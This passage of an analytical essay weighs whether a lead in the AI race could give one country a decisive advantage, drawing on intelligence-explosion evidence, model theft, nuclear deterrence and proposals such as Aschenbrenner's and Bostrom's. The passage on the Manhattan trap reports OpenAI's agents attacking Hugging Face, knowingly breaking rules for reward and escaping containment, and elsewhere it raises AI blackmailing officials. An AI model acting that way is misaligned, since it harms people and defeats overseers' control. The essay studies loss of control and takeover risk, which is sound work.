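How reassuring this is depends on how quickly AI moves through the levels. If each level is one doubling, a 15-level gap represents five years of progress when capability doubles every four months, but only 30 weeks when it doubles every two weeks. The paper's levels are illustrative, so no one knows whether 15 would be enough. Still, no one can judge from a lead in months whether the leader is dominant without some idea of how fast AI is progressing.

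Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons to think that rivals will stay close to the leader. If each improvement takes more chips and data than the last, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one. But these reasons weaken if AI finds more efficient ways to train AI, since each discovery could then help with the next. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether such discoveries would get harder too quickly for an intelligence explosion to continue.

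An intelligence explosion could also leave the leading lab without a decisive advantage, because the lab has one only if someone there or in its government still controls the AI. Faster progress leaves less time to test each new system before it builds the next one. The two-week column of the table therefore shows the largest leads, but also the case in which the leader is most likely to lose control of its AI. This seems to be one of the best reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion would give whoever started it a decisive advantage.

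The paper puts its doubts into a payoff table like those in the game-theoretic models. It cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as each country gets if both hold back, and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, in this table a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing instead of 0. Doubt about the value of winning therefore weakens the case for racing, but doesn't by itself give a government a reason to stop.

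### How long leads have lasted

So far, no AI model has stayed in front for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

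These numbers overstate how often one company overtakes another, because they include cases where a company's new model overtakes its own previous one. For example, in Epoch AI's list of leading reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, OpenAI's o1 comes directly after OpenAI's o1-mini.

The pattern is quite different for countries. Epoch AI found, in data that run to December 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This record gives little support to an American company that expects to dominate the others, but rather more to a US government that expects to stay ahead of China.

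Rivals can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or "weights". From January to late May 2026, the best of these were about four months behind the best models of any kind, according to Epoch AI. That gap is slightly longer than the three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch's four-month figure depends on a generous test, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader unless the leader is significantly better. If the open-weight model's estimated score must exceed the leader's, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

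Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their most capable models. On one visual reasoning test, which asks about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

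At a doubling time of four months, lags like these would make the leader's AI only two or three times as capable as its rival's. That might win a lot of customers, but it seems very unlikely to be enough for world domination. A decisive advantage would require either a much longer lag or much faster progress, so it matters whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

### Has the explosion started?

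AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure may be unreliable. But even as a rough estimate, it suggests a big change in six months.

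Any effect on the pace of progress is harder to find. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for models without reasoning. An explosion would presumably bend the line upwards. Epoch AI notes that the earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. These new methods are a more ordinary explanation for the acceleration, since neither required AI to run the research.

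A straight line on the index doesn't rule out a feedback loop. Index points aren't a natural unit, so steady growth in points could hide accelerating growth in something more important. AI might also be speeding up research just enough to offset the growing difficulty of each new step.

One possible obstacle is that automated researchers would need to learn from failed experiments, and models may be poor at this. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that models playing a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, over and over showed little evidence of learning from their mistakes. A lab might get around this by training each new model on records of the previous model's failures.

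On this evidence, AI is helping to build AI, but the help hasn't yet produced runaway growth that anybody outside the companies can see.

### Stealing the lead

A rival that can't invent the leader's AI might steal it. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets the result of months of work. *Against racing to AGI* describes five security levels, the highest of which can keep out the top-priority operations of the best-resourced states. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and according to the paper, a quick fix is very unlikely to take them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

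Theft would do the most damage to a lead during an intelligence explosion. If Chinese spies copied an American model every two weeks, China would never be more than two weeks behind. Even at the faster pace, the American AI would then be only twice as capable as the Chinese one, instead of 400 times as capable.

Delaney objects that China might not have enough chips to compete even with the same model. If it stole the model but had only a tenth as many chips, it could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, so it would fall behind again unless it kept stealing. Theft therefore shortens a lead in software much more than a lead in chips.

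AI might also help companies protect their models. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks AI is probably finding many of them. Anthropic had let selected partners use Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs before the public could use it. A leading company could likewise fix vulnerabilities in its own systems before its rivals had a tool good enough to find them.

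But the same tool would help a thief find holes that the company had missed, and nobody knows which side will benefit more.

### Turning better AI into military power

To defeat an army, a lab that kept its lead would still need large numbers of drones, missiles and ships. Robotics has progressed more slowly than software, which makes it harder to automate the factories that would build these weapons. *Against racing to AGI* cites a historical study of earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

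Predictions of dominance tend to lack serious analysis of how hard the necessary technology would be to build. In an essay published by Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho make this criticism of forecasts of nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft, which they say often rest only on AI getting more capable. The same criticism applies to many imagined superweapons.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories. A leader that could shut down a rival's communications while protecting its own would have a big advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

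### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Even a country with far better conventional forces would have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let it do so. Until 1945, an invader had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy its cities, but a nuclear missile can destroy a city even while the army is undefeated.

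Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, but it can't safely invade as long as some North Korean weapons would survive an American attack. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more.

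To escape this situation, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

AI might make the first of these easier by locating weapons that are currently hard to find. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move others on trucks or trains. The opposing case, made in an article from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, is that a sufficiently advanced AI could combine data from many sensors to detect a submarine by its wake or by tiny changes in water temperature, and could also track mobile launchers continuously. If all of a country's hidden weapons could be found, it could no longer be sure of striking back.

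However, according to the article, AI is likely to help the side that is hiding too. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment. AI could run fleets of underwater drones that move and sound like missile submarines, or insert fake images into a satellite feed. Any decisive lead in this contest might be short and hard to recognise at the time.

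Fearon adds that a disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, and it could never rehearse the attack on the real targets. An AI might forecast a 99% chance of success, but nobody could check the forecast without starting a nuclear war. Delaney considers a plan in which tiny drones jam the launch mechanisms with small explosions, and thinks it might still leave dozens of warheads usable.

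A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons looks more promising, since it could affect all of them at once. Fearon proposes countering this by disconnecting those systems much more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes to authenticate orders. If an attack only cut communications, the disruption would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered.

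Perfect missile defence looks harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheap. If every missile became useless, a frightened government could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, perhaps along the routes drug traffickers use. Fearon seems to doubt that AI would catch all of the smugglers too.

His case is weaker because countermeasures take time and, as he concedes, their speed depends on politics and organisation. A government that took three years to rebuild its command systems might be vulnerable throughout an intelligence explosion that lasted six months. But the attacker would also need time to build its sensors and missiles, and putting more trucks on the road is usually quicker than building a system that can find every truck.

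The second weakness seems more serious. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the people in charge of the weapons. He considers this fanciful, and says that if it happened, nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems. That may be true, but an AI with this ability would give its owner a decisive advantage without needing to locate submarines.

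Fearon's argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. The leader could use better targeting, drones and cyberattacks against a country such as Brazil or Indonesia, which couldn't threaten to destroy Washington in return. A country could therefore coerce most of the world while still falling well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The leader looks much less likely to dominate China or Russia completely, unless progress becomes very fast and the leader keeps its secrets and stays in control of the AI.

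### Findings that would settle the dispute

Evidence on the speed of progress would probably change the most minds. An intelligence explosion would look much less likely if AI were leading most of the research at several companies and the index were still rising by 14 points a year. It would look much more likely if progress became several times faster while companies used about the same number of chips, because better software would then be producing better software without new hardware.

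Measuring leads in capability as well as time would also help. If the lag stayed at four months while the capability gap grew from 8 index points to 30, the leader would be pulling away quickly, even though the lag looked stable.

Security is easier to test. A government could order its best hackers to try to steal a model from a domestic company. If they repeatedly failed, the argument that espionage keeps leads short would be much weaker.

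Military evidence will be harder to get, because a navy that learned to track every enemy submarine would keep quiet about it. Its rivals' behaviour might still provide some evidence. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if the oceans became transparent, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could move its own to Lake Baikal. Submarines in either lake would be a fairly strong sign that a country no longer believed the sea could hide them.

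When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute article, there is unlikely to be anything like those filters for AI, so other countries might not detect a superintelligence. A government might therefore have to decide whether its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage before anyone could show that such an advantage was possible.

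## What is the case for letting one power win?

A government far enough ahead in AI to dominate its rivals could order them to stop racing. Some writers think this is the best way to end the race, because rivals who can't trust each other will keep racing until somebody can make them stop. They disagree about which power should dominate, how big a lead it would need and what it should do afterwards. Most people would probably see such dominance as a reason to keep anyone from getting that far ahead.

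### A single agency at the top

The most general argument doesn't depend on AI. Rival powers may all see that an arms race is making them poorer and less safe, yet none of them can make the others stop. An agency above them could, and if it were strong enough to prevent any challenge to its own position, nobody could restart the race later. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls such an agency a singleton and lists arms races first among the problems it could solve. Bostrom also worries that one state or clique might get superintelligence and use it against everyone else. The clique might then become a singleton itself, but he thinks a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more equally.

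A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a friendly machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced on each other without a government. Bostrom therefore gives a reason to want something that can coordinate the world, but no reason to think an American victory is a good way to get it. He warns that creating a singleton by force could be harmful when its opponents are powerful, although he thinks resisting one could be harmful too.

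The obvious problem is that the singleton might be a bad one. East Germans could compare their country with West Germany, and millions of them left. Nobody could leave a bad singleton, because there would be nowhere else to go, and good enough surveillance might keep it in power forever.

### Racing early to avoid a worse race

*In defense of the arms races that end arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that arms races are wasteful and unsafe but argues that an early race can sometimes prevent a worse one later. If the United States had kept building up its forces after 1945, it might have had enough bargaining power to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the world would then have avoided the huge arsenals that followed. A fast race can also limit the number of competitors. If both superpowers had developed nuclear weapons slowly, many more groups might have acquired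 them at about the same time, and deterrence and treaties are harder to sustain among many groups.

The post argues that people should work out AI algorithms early, while computers are still too weak for a bad algorithm to do much harm. This argument made more sense when researchers had little hardware, but a race now also increases spending on hardware. Investors in Stargate, an American data-centre venture, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes. By comparison, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost around $30 billion in today's money.

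The author later backed away from the post-1945 example, agreeing that people could dispute it on several grounds. A commenter had pointed out that most people at the time expected capitalism and communism to coexist, so a worse race later didn't look inevitable to them. The author came to prefer a milder idea, in which a country shows that it could win a race and so its rivals decide not to start one. This works only if the advantage looks lasting. Otherwise the demonstration may spur the rival to move faster, as Sputnik did with the Americans in 1957.

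The case also depends on the "good guys" winning and staying good. When a reader complained that this was too subjective, the author replied that the winner's values should be close to your own. Xi Jinping could accept that standard and reach the opposite conclusion about who should win.

### Aschenbrenner's plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a much more specific plan in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

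1. Whoever gets superintelligence first will soon have a decisive military advantage. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. AI could squeeze decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.
2. China could win. It builds power stations far faster than America does, and it could steal the American algorithms.
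3. A dictator with superintelligence might rule forever, because robot soldiers and police don't mutiny.
4. Keeping superintelligence under control may require slowing down at a critical moment, perhaps by six months. Only a country with a comfortable lead can afford to do this.
5. A treaty wouldn't hold, because either side could win everything by secretly breaking it.
6. The democracies should therefore get about two years ahead. When China can see that it will lose, America should offer it a deal. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and stay out of China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and a ban on proliferation.

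The deal is modelled on what the United States did with nuclear technology, when it helped other countries with civilian uses in exchange for their not developing nuclear weapons. American military power ultimately backed that bargain.

The argument about treaties is better than it may look. In the 1980s, the superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals fairly safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating wouldn't have changed much. An agreement to have no warheads would have been much less stable, since the first country to cheat could have threatened everyone. Aschenbrenner thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason.

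A lead is also useful in his plan because it gives the leader time to pause. A country two years ahead can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, whereas one two months ahead would fall four months behind. The models of racing discussed earlier support this point. He expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and saw a real chance that the race would end in the middle of a world war, and he didn't claim that the plan was safe.

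### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants several democracies to hold the lead together. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he calls for a coalition that uses AI to "achieve robust military superiority". The democracies would then be too strong for autocracies to conquer or sabotage, and might make their advantage last. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of this view expect the coalition to press other countries into a non-proliferation regime, and perhaps to promote democratic reform.

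Sharing the lead in AI with allies looks safer than giving it to Washington alone, because Japan or France could object if an American president abused it. But the allies would need leverage to make their objections count, and because the leading models are all American, that leverage would have to come from something else, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark says he thinks the strategy is against America's own security interests. He reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

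In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says it is deeply unclear whether our political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give us. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to January 26 and recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. A critic in Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects that Amodei recommends an entente of good democracies against bad autocracies while refining AI for the American military, whose commander-in-chief had just invaded a sovereign country.

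In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly compared with AI, which had gone in four years from barely being able to code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This is awkward for his case for the entente, because an alliance of democracies is slower than a single government. By September he was also calling for AI companies to slow down, which is compatible with keeping a lead only if China slows down too or is well behind.

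### What has happened to the assumptions

The proposals differ in how much they demand of the leader and its rivals.

| Proposal | Lead required | Rival's response | Winner's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's singleton | None in particular, since agreement could also create one | Consents or can't resist | To solve problems that separate powers can't |
| *In defense of the arms races that end arms races* | Large and visibly lasting | Gives up racing | Close to those of whoever supports the race |
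| Aschenbrenner's plan | About two years | Doesn't attack, then accepts a deal | Safety, non-proliferation and leaving rivals alone |
| Amodei's entente | Enough for military superiority, even if temporary at first | Can't undermine the democracies | To protect democracy and perhaps spread it |

America looks far from having a two-year lead. With its average lead of recent years, a six-month pause for safety would leave it only about a month ahead of China. That lead is measured by released models, and may not be the one that matters during an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner also relied on two policies to widen the lead. He called the American controls on chip exports "incredibly prescient", but the US government has since relaxed them. He also wanted the labs to secure their secrets before key breakthroughs leaked, which he thought could happen within 12 to 24 months. That period ended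 in June 2026, and there is little sign that the companies can keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service.

His forecast about China has been no more accurate so far. He expected Beijing to make an extraordinary effort once it understood what AGI meant, but public evidence still shows a government more interested in factories than in AGI. This makes it easier for America to stay ahead but weakens the case for hurrying.

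The winner's aims may have changed most. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would want a global safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, that is, pursue the goals its makers intended. Trump opposes global regulation of AI. He might feel differently about rules that America wrote and enforced, but he hasn't proposed any.

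Amodei learned from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon how hard it is to set conditions for the government his technology is supposed to help. A company can't safely assume that a democratic government will use its lead in AI as the company intended.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman think the plan would fail even if a better president and a longer lead fixed these problems. They grant the advocates' main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their survival first. But they argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race is too dangerous to run, a problem they call the Manhattan trap.

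A Chinese government that shared these assumptions would see an American project as a threat to its existence even before anyone had built advanced AI. It might attack data centres or chip factories, hoping that a cyberattack or a limited strike wouldn't bring nuclear retaliation. In one war game about an AI race, the players who were behind regularly went to war. That is only weak evidence about real governments, because the players weren't risking any lives.

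If China didn't realise what was happening, America might avoid an attack, but Katzke and Futerman say that America would then have no rival to race against. Secrecy probably wouldn't work either, because the data centres would be enormous and use a great deal of electricity. China might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be very close, and America would have no time to spare for safety.

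Better security doesn't solve America's problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and America loses its lead. If they can't, China can avoid losing only by using force. Moving the whole project to a few well-guarded sites would make the research harder to steal, but it would also make the project easier to bomb.

Suppose America finishes anyway. It would then have a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces, so losing control of it would threaten America's own survival. Getting so far ahead would also require rapid progress, leaving little time for testing. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. OpenAI failed to contain those agents even though they were nowhere near able to defeat an army.

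If the system does obey, whichever company, agency or project leader gives it orders would have the same advantage over the rest of America that America had over China. The Supreme Court could rule against them but could not enforce the ruling. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was meant to defend.

AI Frontiers' shorter version of the argument describes war, loss of control and tyranny at home as successive barriers to winning. Even with an 80% chance of getting past each one, a country would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all three. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but to be optimistic about the plan, an advocate has to be fairly optimistic about getting past every barrier.

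But even if China isn't racing yet, Washington could still want a head start in case China begins later, which is more or less what Aschenbrenner had in mind. America might get far ahead before Beijing noticed the danger, but it would have to do so quietly, and American leaders have publicly announced that they intend to dominate.

Advocates can also give up the assumption of a decisive advantage and aim for a smaller lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. China might go to war to stop America from gaining a lead large enough to enforce peace, but it would have much less reason to attack over a smaller one. However, a smaller lead wouldn't let America force China to stop, so it wouldn't end the race.

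### Would China strike first or refuse the terms?

Rendall and colleagues also see loss of control and war as risks of racing, and they add that America might lose. Developers who ignore safety may well be faster. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects presumably had no chance of winning, but the survey shows that a careful American lab can't count on its competitors being careful.

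They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that racing would lead to a preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either superpower bombing a nuclear-armed rival over computers that look harmless. They think an attack is more likely if one side's AI is visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power, and President Kennedy put the odds of such a war at between one in three and even.

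An AI race could also lead to a war that nobody planned. It could encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. It could make a dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to strike first, and then either to accept American terms or to be weak enough for America to disarm it at an acceptable cost. It is hard to see why a government would hold off attacking and then give in. Chinese leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't attack, but they won't make concessions to stop it either. Leaders who take it seriously enough to accept America's terms would probably also consider bombing the data centres. The plan works best if they become convinced only when it is too late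 for an attack to save them.

Aschenbrenner hoped that a generous offer would make an attack unnecessary, but that depends on how far Beijing trusts America. Suppose Chinese leaders value their present independence at 100 and ruin or conquest at 0. A strike has a 40% chance of preserving their independence and otherwise leads to ruin, so it is worth 40. Life under the deal is worth 70 if America keeps its word and 0 if it doesn't. If the leaders think there is a 50% chance America will keep its word, the deal is worth only 35 and they attack. At 60%, it is worth 42 and they sign.

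These numbers are made up, but the problem is real. After signing, China would have no way to punish America for breaking its promise of non-interference. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" does not make that promise more believable, since the Soviet Union ceased to exist that year. America could make it more believable by offering the deal earlier, while China could still retaliate. That would be safer, but it would be a negotiated settlement between rivals, not a victory.

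China might also refuse the deal without attacking and carry on building its own AI. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of racing what the winner would do if it had AGI a year before China. The winner could try to wreck the Chinese programme by hacking, or ask the United Nations to approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could license its AI to China. Or it could have a year of rapid economic growth and let China catch up. The essay suggests real governments would choose whatever was easiest.

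It compares the situation with 1945, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb and had no long-term plan for keeping it that way. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow at once, which might in theory have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen. Aschenbrenner does at least have a plan for the year after victory. But he writes that negotiating would be China's "only option", and if Beijing disagreed, an American president would have to choose between letting China catch up and using force.

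### When restraint hands the lead to someone worse

Advocates of racing can reply that their critics overlook the dangers of stopping. If America held back and China didn't, the world would still risk losing control of advanced AI, and a dictatorship would be in charge of developing it. This is the strongest argument for racing, and it doesn't require a flattering view of America. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors to find them. But his argument also counts against a permanent American monopoly, which would end competition between countries.

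The reply succeeds in some cases. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government builds superintelligence because it prefers a 10% risk of losing control to a 20% risk that China will build one. However, the example leaves out the other two dangers in the Manhattan trap. If there is also a 10% chance that racing starts a war and a 5% chance that victory ends democracy at home, the total risk from racing is about 23%, and the government should hold back. If it thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was 50%, it should still race.

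The reply is strongest when China would very probably go ahead anyway and has the means to succeed. It is weaker if America might lose the race, or if America's racing persuades China to join. If a government raises the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 60% by announcing a race, it can't use the 60% to justify the announcement.

The case also depends on how much worse the other side's victory would be. If a superintelligence escapes human control, it makes little difference whether its builders were in California or Hangzhou. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. Somebody who thinks AI is fairly easy to control can reasonably worry more about China winning than about losing control. But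 if they think control is very hard, they should probably agree with Compton that defeat is better than risking everyone's lives.

The same project shows how the reply can go out of date. The Americans had a good reason to start, which was the fear of a German bomb. But according to *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, they carried on after it had become obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a genuine rival project.

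At present the reply supports keeping and guarding a lead more than it supports racing to build superintelligence. Better security at the labs makes sense whether a country races or pauses, because in both cases it doesn't want rivals to steal its models. The reply is also a much better argument against stopping alone than against stopping together under an agreement that each side can check. But if Beijing began pooling the country's best chips and researchers in one secret project and refused to discuss limits, the case for an American race would become a lot stronger.

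## Can the power to keep the peace be separated from the power to destroy?

A country that had won the race and wanted only to stop others from building dangerous AI would need the same abilities an aggressor would want. It would have to find secret projects anywhere in the world, including inside foreign military bases, and shut them down if their owners refused to. It would also need immunity from retaliation, because a country that could still destroy the enforcer's capital could ignore its orders.

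### The enforcer's tools

To find a hidden data centre, the enforcer would have to watch power stations, chip shipments and military sites, and probably read the messages of the people who work there. Satellites and intercepts good enough for this would also show where a country keeps its missile launchers. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that at one point in the Cold War the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. He was sure his side could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. A Soviet admiral who learned of this would have had to consider that his country might no longer be able to strike back, even if the Americans planned only to watch.

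An enforcer could stop a training run by hiding malicious software in the data centre's computers, or by bombing the building. Software that can get into a guarded data centre could probably, with some changes, get into a power grid or an air defence network. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. A missile that can reach a data centre under a mountain can also reach a command bunker.

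A country immune from retaliation is free to threaten everyone else, even though a shield can't hurt anyone by itself. Protecting weapons so that they survive an attack can also look like preparation for launching one. Bostrom gives the example of hardened missile silos. A country with enough of them could be sure of striking back, but that many missiles might also be able to destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike.

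A hegemon could sincerely promise to use its tools only against dangerous AI. Its rivals would still have to plan for the next government, which would inherit the tools but might not keep the promise. Police officers also carry guns that could be used for robbery, and most people accept this because courts and elections can restrain the police. It is much less clear what could restrain a hegemon.

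The danger is probably greatest before the enforcer is ready, which is the problem behind the Manhattan trap. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Bostrom's urn

A world with no enforcer might be even more dangerous. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

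An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had instead allowed anyone to make a bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but some students would guess the reason for the ban, and people would hide some of the materials. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

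Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly today's, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

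Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5% of the world's population.

He describes four ways in which a technology could do this:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's imagined example |
|---|---|---|
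| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something hugely destructive | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real thing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

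AI could fit several of these types. Bostrom suggests that a race to superintelligence could be Type 2a, because developers have reasons to trade safety for speed. An AI that taught amateurs to make a deadly virus would be Type 1. If the whole world agreed to build a superintelligence it wrongly believed to be safe, that would be Type 0. An enforcer would not help in that case, because it would have made the same mistake.

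### His remedies and their costs

Bostrom sees only limited promise in halting technology or improving human nature. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and he thinks halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones where possible, but argues that a general solution needs much stronger policing within countries and much stronger international governance.

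His picture of such policing is deliberately unpleasant. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to AI systems. Officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

Global governance would deal with the first-strike problem by ordering every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Bostrom adds that the governing institution might keep a nuclear arsenal of its own in case somebody cheated, which would make the peacekeeper the only nuclear power. He also accepts that a single superpower would satisfy his hypothesis if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. He doesn't conclude that this would be desirable overall, and says other considerations could outweigh it.

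One objection is that nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom leaves the question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. He says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who puts it at 5% has a much weaker reason to accept them than someone who puts it at 50%. The estimate also seems hard to lower much, because a black ball could still turn up after a century of harmless inventions.

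Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever gained control of the system could use it to run a police state. But he argues that a system designed carefully in a calm period could prevent a worse one from being built in a panic, and that its designers could require several independent parties to consent before anyone used it. That requirement might work, but the parties would have to stay independent under a government that could watch all of them.

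Policing within countries also does little to prevent war between them. Bostrom concedes that stronger social control may have made wars worse, because modern states used it to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. If China and America could each watch every citizen, they might protect themselves from amateur virus-makers without reducing the risk of war with each other.

The hypothesis is weakest as an argument for seeking dominance, because it gives people a reason to want an enforcer but doesn't show that any country could become one safely. The incentive to attack a country that is close to dominance is itself a Type 2a vulnerability, so a country that seeks dominance to protect the world from black balls might draw one in the process.

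### Could enforcement be purely defensive?

Rivals would have less to fear from an enforcer that could protect people without being able to conquer them. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma depends on whether attacking or defending has the advantage (the offence-defence balance) and whether people can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and people cannot tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

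Eric Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) proposes that each side use AI to build defensive systems on a huge scale and to let the other verify that its weapons could do only what it claimed. The inspections would rely on "structured transparency", which reveals only the facts needed for a particular check.

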